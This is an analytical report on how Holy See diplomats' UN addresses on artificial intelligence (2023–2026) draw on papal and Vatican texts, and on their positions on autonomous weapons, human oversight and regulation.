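Parolin's request in 2024 was more detailed than the one in 2025. At the UN's Summit of the Future, a few days before his general debate speech, he called for a regulatory framework for AI ethics covering the technology's whole life cycle. According to *Ending poverty, arms race and regulating AI are key priorities* (Christian, 2024), the framework would address data protection, accountability, bias and the effects on employment. The 2025 address includes accountability but not data protection or bias,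 and it discusses employment in a separate section.

In September 2026, Parolin told a high-level meeting on AI that it was necessary to "embrace the concept of limits" and that the international community has a duty to govern technological change, according to Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Parolin addresses UN meetings on AI, Declaration on Right to Development*. The quoted passages do not specify the limits or who would enforce them.

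A few days later, in the general debate, he focused on responsibility for autonomous weapons. According to InfoVaticana's *Parolin defiende ante la ONU la vida* (2026), the Holy See wants it always to be possible to establish who designed, authorised and used a system, and who answers for its decisions. A treaty could require armies to keep records of this, which makes the demand for human oversight more practical. InfoVaticana's account of the speech does not mention a moratorium, but the Holy See asked for one again in Geneva two months later.

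The Holy See has also extended its demand for human oversight beyond weapons. In 2023, Gallagher asked for human oversight of weapon systems, though he also objected to algorithms deciding people's futures. Balestrero told the Global Dialogue that every critical choice by an automated system must be subject to human oversight, which would include decisions on loans, medical treatment and prison sentences.

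The Holy See seems to have stopped asking for an International Organization for Artificial Intelligence. The proposal does not appear in Gallagher's Security Council statement or in the 2025 address. The Holy See also did not raise it in its June 2026 statement on the scientific panel, where it would have fit naturally. There it only welcomed the panel and hoped that the panel's first report would help governments in their discussions.

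## How closely do the addresses follow papal teaching?

The two addresses follow papal and Vatican texts closely, often word for word, when they describe AI and its dangers. Their requests to governments use much less papal wording. In 2023, Gallagher drew his description of AI from two speeches by Pope Francis. The 2025 address has one footnoted quotation from Pope Leo XIV about AI, but most of its other sentences on AI come, without a footnote, from a note that two Vatican departments published under Francis.

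### The main matches

The older of the two speeches that the 2023 address draws on, *Meeting with the Participants in the Plenary Assembly* (Francis, 2020), discusses how digital technology is changing human action. Francis prepared this February 2020 speech for the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that studies bioethics, and the Academy's president read it out for him. In the later speech, *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Rome Call" Meeting* (Francis, 2023), he spoke to religious leaders and technology executives about a voluntary set of AI principles.

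The 2025 text draws on Leo's 10 May 2025 address to the cardinals, two days after his election, and on the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence. It also echoes *Laudato si'*, Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment.

| Year | Wording in the address | Wording in the source | Source | Footnote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | "digital galaxy we inhabit, and specifically artificial intelligence" | "digital galaxy, and specifically artificial intelligence" | Francis, 28 February 2020 | No |
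| 2023 | "A personal act is now the point of convergence" | The same | Francis, 28 February 2020 | Yes, with the wrong year |
| 2023 | "entrusted to an algorithm" | The same | Francis, 10 January 2023 | Yes |
| 2023 | "foster the humane development of new technologies" | "foster a humane development of new technologies" | Francis, 10 January 2023 | No |
| 2025 | "another industrial revolution" | The same | Leo XIV, 10 May 2025 | Yes |
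| 2025 | "trained on human creativity" | "trained on the results of human creativity" | *Antiqua et Nova* | No |
| 2025 | "not foreseen by its programmers" | The same | *Antiqua et Nova* | No |
| 2025 | "solvable through technology alone" | "solvable through technological means alone" | *Antiqua et Nova* | No |
| 2025 | "healthier, more human, more social integral development" | "healthier, more human, more social, more integral" | *Laudato si'* | No |

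### What Gallagher took from Francis in 2023

Gallagher's footnote dates the quotation about personal acts to 28 February 2023, but the year should be 2020. The mistake could easily mislead someone checking the source, because Francis gave a speech to the Academy on 20 February 2023.

The last of the three AI footnotes, "Ibid.", correctly cites the Rome Call address for the passage on human rights as common ground. But in that address Francis was quoting his own 2020 speech. Two of the three papal quotations in Gallagher's AI passage therefore date from early 2020, well before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. That may be why in it he worries about algorithms that help to make decisions and doesn't mention chatbots or machine-made text.

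Gallagher's cuts changed the meaning of one quotation. In the Rome Call address, Francis warned against discrimination and added that the way people treat "the last and least" shows how they value all human life. He then gave the example of asylum seekers, whose lives and futures he did not want an algorithm to decide. Gallagher left out the asylum seekers, joined the two remaining parts with an ellipsis, and applied the result to every situation, including autonomous weapons.

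This is a fair extension, because Francis offered asylum only as an example. But Francis was talking about an official deciding a vulnerable person's case, and the Holy See added the application to weapons in this passage. A government could consistently accept Francis's point about asylum and reject Gallagher's about missiles, for instance by arguing that refusing a refugee and hitting a tank raise different moral questions.

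In another passage, Gallagher borrowed from Francis without quotation marks. Francis had described the Rome Call as a useful tool for dialogue among all, to foster a humane development of technology, and then introduced the passage on human rights. Gallagher kept this order and much of the wording, but replaced the Rome Call with the Global Digital Compact. The change suited his audience, since UN member states were about to negotiate the Compact.

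The Rome Call for AI Ethics is a short declaration. According to the Rome Call's *The call*, the Academy for Life signed it on 28 February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government's innovation ministry. Its backers promote "algor-ethics", the ethical design and use of algorithms. Catholic World Report (2020) lists its principles as transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, security and privacy. Jewish and Muslim delegations took part in the January 2023 meeting.

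The Call has no legal force and is not Church teaching. Before the signing, the Vatican (2020) described it as "not an official text of the Academy" and as a document of shared commitments. Gallagher mentioned the Call only in the title of a footnoted source. He quoted Francis's speech about the Call, which has more authority in the Church than the Call itself.

Gallagher also left out much of the 2020 speech. Neither of his AI passages mentions its warnings about power. Francis said that a select few "know everything about us while we know nothing about them", and that knowledge and wealth were accumulating in a few hands, with grave risks for democracy. He also thought it was not enough to trust the moral sense of researchers and developers, and called for "intermediate social bodies" that could express the ethical views of users and educators. These sound more like consumer groups or professional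 associations than a UN agency.

Gallagher's requests for the International Organization for Artificial Intelligence, the treaty on autonomous weapons and the moratorium have no counterpart in either papal speech. They came from the Holy See's disarmament diplomacy or from wider UN discussions, and he cited no pope for them.

### The Vatican note behind the 2025 text

The 2025 address quotes Leo almost exactly, and its footnote gives the right date. Leo was explaining to the cardinals why he had chosen his name. Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution with *Rerum novarum*, and the Church now had to respond to another industrial revolution and to developments in AI that pose new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour. The text on the Holy See Mission's website omits the words between "revolution" and "artificial intelligence". Leo listed the two separately, whereas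 the shortened version makes AI itself the revolution, which is probably close to what he meant.

The next several sentences follow *Antiqua et Nova*, in places almost phrase by phrase. The remark that intelligence is an essential aspect of humans as beings made in God's image comes from the note's first paragraph. The statements on imitation, creativity and unforeseen results come from another paragraph of its introduction, in the same order. None of the address's 32 footnotes mentions the note.

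The Holy See made small cuts to the wording of *Antiqua et Nova* that change its meaning. The note describes AI as designed to make "certain choices" autonomously, but in the address AI "makes choices autonomously", which is a stronger claim. The note also connects unforeseen results with "ethical responsibility and human safety". The address has "ethics and safety", omitting "responsibility", which would have linked it to Gallagher's main concern in 2023, the difficulty of saying who is responsible for a decision.

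The address departs further from the note after remarking that AI's products rival or surpass what people can do. It adds only that this raises concerns about AI's "potential impact on humanity", whereas the note warns that AI can produce text and images that people cannot tell from human work, and that this could worsen a crisis of truth in public life. The 2025 address has a part called "Truth", where this warning would have fitted well, but the Holy See used that part to object to new interpretations of human rights language.

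*Antiqua et Nova* also makes an argument that the address leaves unstated. It warns that equating AI too closely with human intelligence encourages people to value one another for the work they can do, which conflicts with the inherent dignity that Gallagher defends in a separate section. This argument helps explain why the section on AI begins with the image of God.

The sentences on the technocratic paradigm come from a later paragraph of the note, which quotes *Laudato si'*. In the encyclical, Francis used the term more broadly, to criticise a habit of treating nature and other people as raw material to control, which he thought had spread from technology into economics and politics. Faith in technical solutions is one symptom of that habit. Gallagher gave the UN the note's shorter definition, the belief that technology alone can solve the world's problems.

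Gallagher says in the address that AI should serve "more social integral development", an odd phrase that comes from the same paragraph. Francis had written there of progress that is "more social, more integral". Whoever adapted the line for the UN merged these last two items in Francis's list with the stock Catholic phrase "integral human development".

A few sentences have no close source in these documents. One is the claim that AI must never replace human moral judgment. The idea is common in Vatican texts, though, and Parolin wrote in a message sent on Leo's behalf to a UN summit on AI in July 2025 that AI cannot replicate moral discernment. Another is the request for rules that ensure transparency, promote accountability and foster inclusion. Those aims overlap with the principles of the Rome Call, but they are so common in statements on AI ethics that the overlap is weak evidence that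 Gallagher drew on it.

The passage on work has no footnote either. Its main idea, that people share in God's creative activity through their work, is central to John Paul II's 1981 encyclical *Laborem exercens*. *Antiqua et Nova* discusses AI and jobs in more detail than the address does. It warns that AI can deskill workers, place them under automated surveillance and confine them to repetitive tasks, so it can harm people who keep their jobs as well as those who lose them.

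The note also discusses some AI researchers' concern that the technology could threaten the survival of whole regions or of humanity. It raises this "existential risk" straight after autonomous weapons, on the grounds that machines able to kill with precision are a small step from machines capable of large-scale destruction. The note was available when the 2025 address was drafted, but the address's AI section covers neither autonomous weapons nor existential risk.

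The differences between the 2023 and 2025 addresses are due at least as much to the drafters' choice of source as to the election of a new pope. The 2025 passage pays attention to dignity and labour, and a quotation from Leo sets its theme. But much of its reasoning comes from *Antiqua et Nova*, which the Vatican published in January 2025, while Francis was still pope.

### How much authority each document has

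The Second Vatican Council, the meeting of the world's bishops in the 1960s, taught that Catholics owe religious assent to a pope's ordinary teaching even when he does not define a dogma. It added that they can judge how firmly a pope intends a teaching from the kind of document it appears in, how often he repeats it and how he expresses it. By this standard, the sources of the two addresses differ considerably.

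*Laudato si'* has the most authority of these papal texts because it is an encyclical. The speeches of 2020 and January 2023 have much less. Popes give hundreds of speeches a year to visiting groups, and a single remark in one of them carries little weight unless the pope repeats it elsewhere.

The Vatican departments (dicasteries) for doctrine and for culture and education issued *Antiqua et Nova* together. Commonweal reports that Francis approved the note, and his approval gives it more standing than a department's own opinion. The note is unusual for the doctrinal department, however. *AI and the Vatican* points out that the department's notes have often corrected errors or reaffirmed disputed teachings, and that this one has a different purpose. Much of it discusses what intelligence is, and it would be hard to say exactly which teaching a Catholic who disagreed with it had rejected.

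Popes and Vatican departments had taught in several forms that a machine must not decide a person's future, so Catholics had reason to take the principle seriously when Gallagher stated it. They had no comparable reason to accept the proposal for an AI organisation, which a Catholic could consider a waste of money.

### From Gallagher's address to Francis's peace message

In at least one case, the wording appeared in one of Gallagher's addresses before it appeared in a papal message. In *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, his message for the annual World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, Francis (2023) wrote that it is imperative to ensure "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight of weapon systems". Gallagher had used the same words at the UN on 26 September 2023, eleven weeks before the Vatican released the message on 14 December.

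Francis may not have taken the idea from Gallagher. The Secretariat of State, where Gallagher works, helps to prepare papal documents, so the same officials may have supplied the sentence for both. Parts of the sentence are older. The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. In May 2014, Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then the Holy See's representative in Geneva, told a meeting of experts that meaningful human involvement was essential in life-and-death decisions. Most likely, campaigners and diplomats worked out the vocabulary in Geneva, and it reached a papal message through statements like Gallagher's.

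Papal teaching and Holy See diplomacy influenced each other. Gallagher borrowed from Francis on the general ethics of AI, but on weapons, where the Holy See had years of negotiating experience, the pope adopted language that his diplomats were already using.

Francis also asked for more than Gallagher had. *In World Peace Day message, Pope warns of risks of AI* (Zengarini, 2023) reports that he urged states to adopt a binding treaty regulating the development and use of AI. Gallagher had asked for a binding instrument only on autonomous weapons, and for civilian AI he had proposed an organisation to share knowledge. In June 2024, Francis told the G7 that states should ultimately ban the use of lethal autonomous weapons. At the General Assembly in September 2025, the Holy See could have quoted Francis's request for a general AI treaty, but it asked instead for "regulatory frameworks", a weaker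 request that leaves room for national laws.

### Leo's encyclical and speeches

Leo's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, published on 25 May 2026, confirms the central demand of the 2023 address. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes Leo's statement that "the decision to use lethal force cannot be delegated" and presents it as part of the Church's long-held position. The organisation campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, so it has an interest in stressing the continuity, but the earlier statements support its claim.

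The rank of the teaching changed most. The commentary *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* describes the main advances on *Antiqua et Nova* as the move from a note by two departments to an encyclical and the wider scope. A Catholic legislator or officer could have treated Gallagher's words on autonomous weapons as the policy of a foreign ministry, but the same principle is harder to set aside in an encyclical.

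Leo's language at the launch was more alarmed than either address. Mares reports in *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be ‘disarmed’* that conversations with industry leaders had helped to convince Leo that AI "needs to be disarmed". Some of them had warned him of autonomous weapons that people could no longer govern effectively. Gallagher's objection in 2023 was that a machine cannot bear moral responsibility for killing, which would apply even to a weapon that obeyed perfectly. The warning Leo passed on is about whether people can control such weapons. It could mean that the machines escape their operators or that governments fail to agree on rules, and these two problems would need different remedies.

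Pope Leo said at Rome's Sapienza University on 14 May 2026 that events in Ukraine, Gaza and the Palestinian territories, Lebanon and Iran showed an "inhuman evolution" in the relationship between war and new technologies (National Catholic Reporter, 2026). He asked for vigilance so that AI would not remove responsibility from human choices, which is close to Gallagher's argument about mixed human and automatic acts. Unlike Leo, Gallagher did not mention AI when he discussed Ukraine and the Middle East in his 2025 address.

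On regulation, the encyclical is close to the 2025 address but more detailed. JURIST's *Pope Leo XIV urges regulation of AI weapons* reports that Leo urged responsibility, transparency and inclusivity at every stage of AI's development and use, almost the same three aims as in the address. In an August 2026 speech to Catholic legislators, published by the Vatican (2026), he quoted a passage calling for "robust legal frameworks, independent oversight, informed users" and politicians who do not abdicate their responsibility. He told the legislators to guide innovation without hindering it, protect privacy and shield users from exploitation. The 2025 address does not mention privacy or exploitation by technology companies, or call for independent oversight. A regulator that depends on the companies it supervises could therefore satisfy the wording of the address but not that of the encyclical.

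Holy See diplomats soon began to use the encyclical at the UN. At an event about it in Geneva on 2 October 2026, Balestrero said that the situation it describes obliges the international community to act, guided by each person's integral development, according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat*. He said that technology will shape the future but "should not decide what kind of future it is". Diplomats can now cite an encyclical on AI, whereas Gallagher in 2023 had to build his case from occasional speeches.
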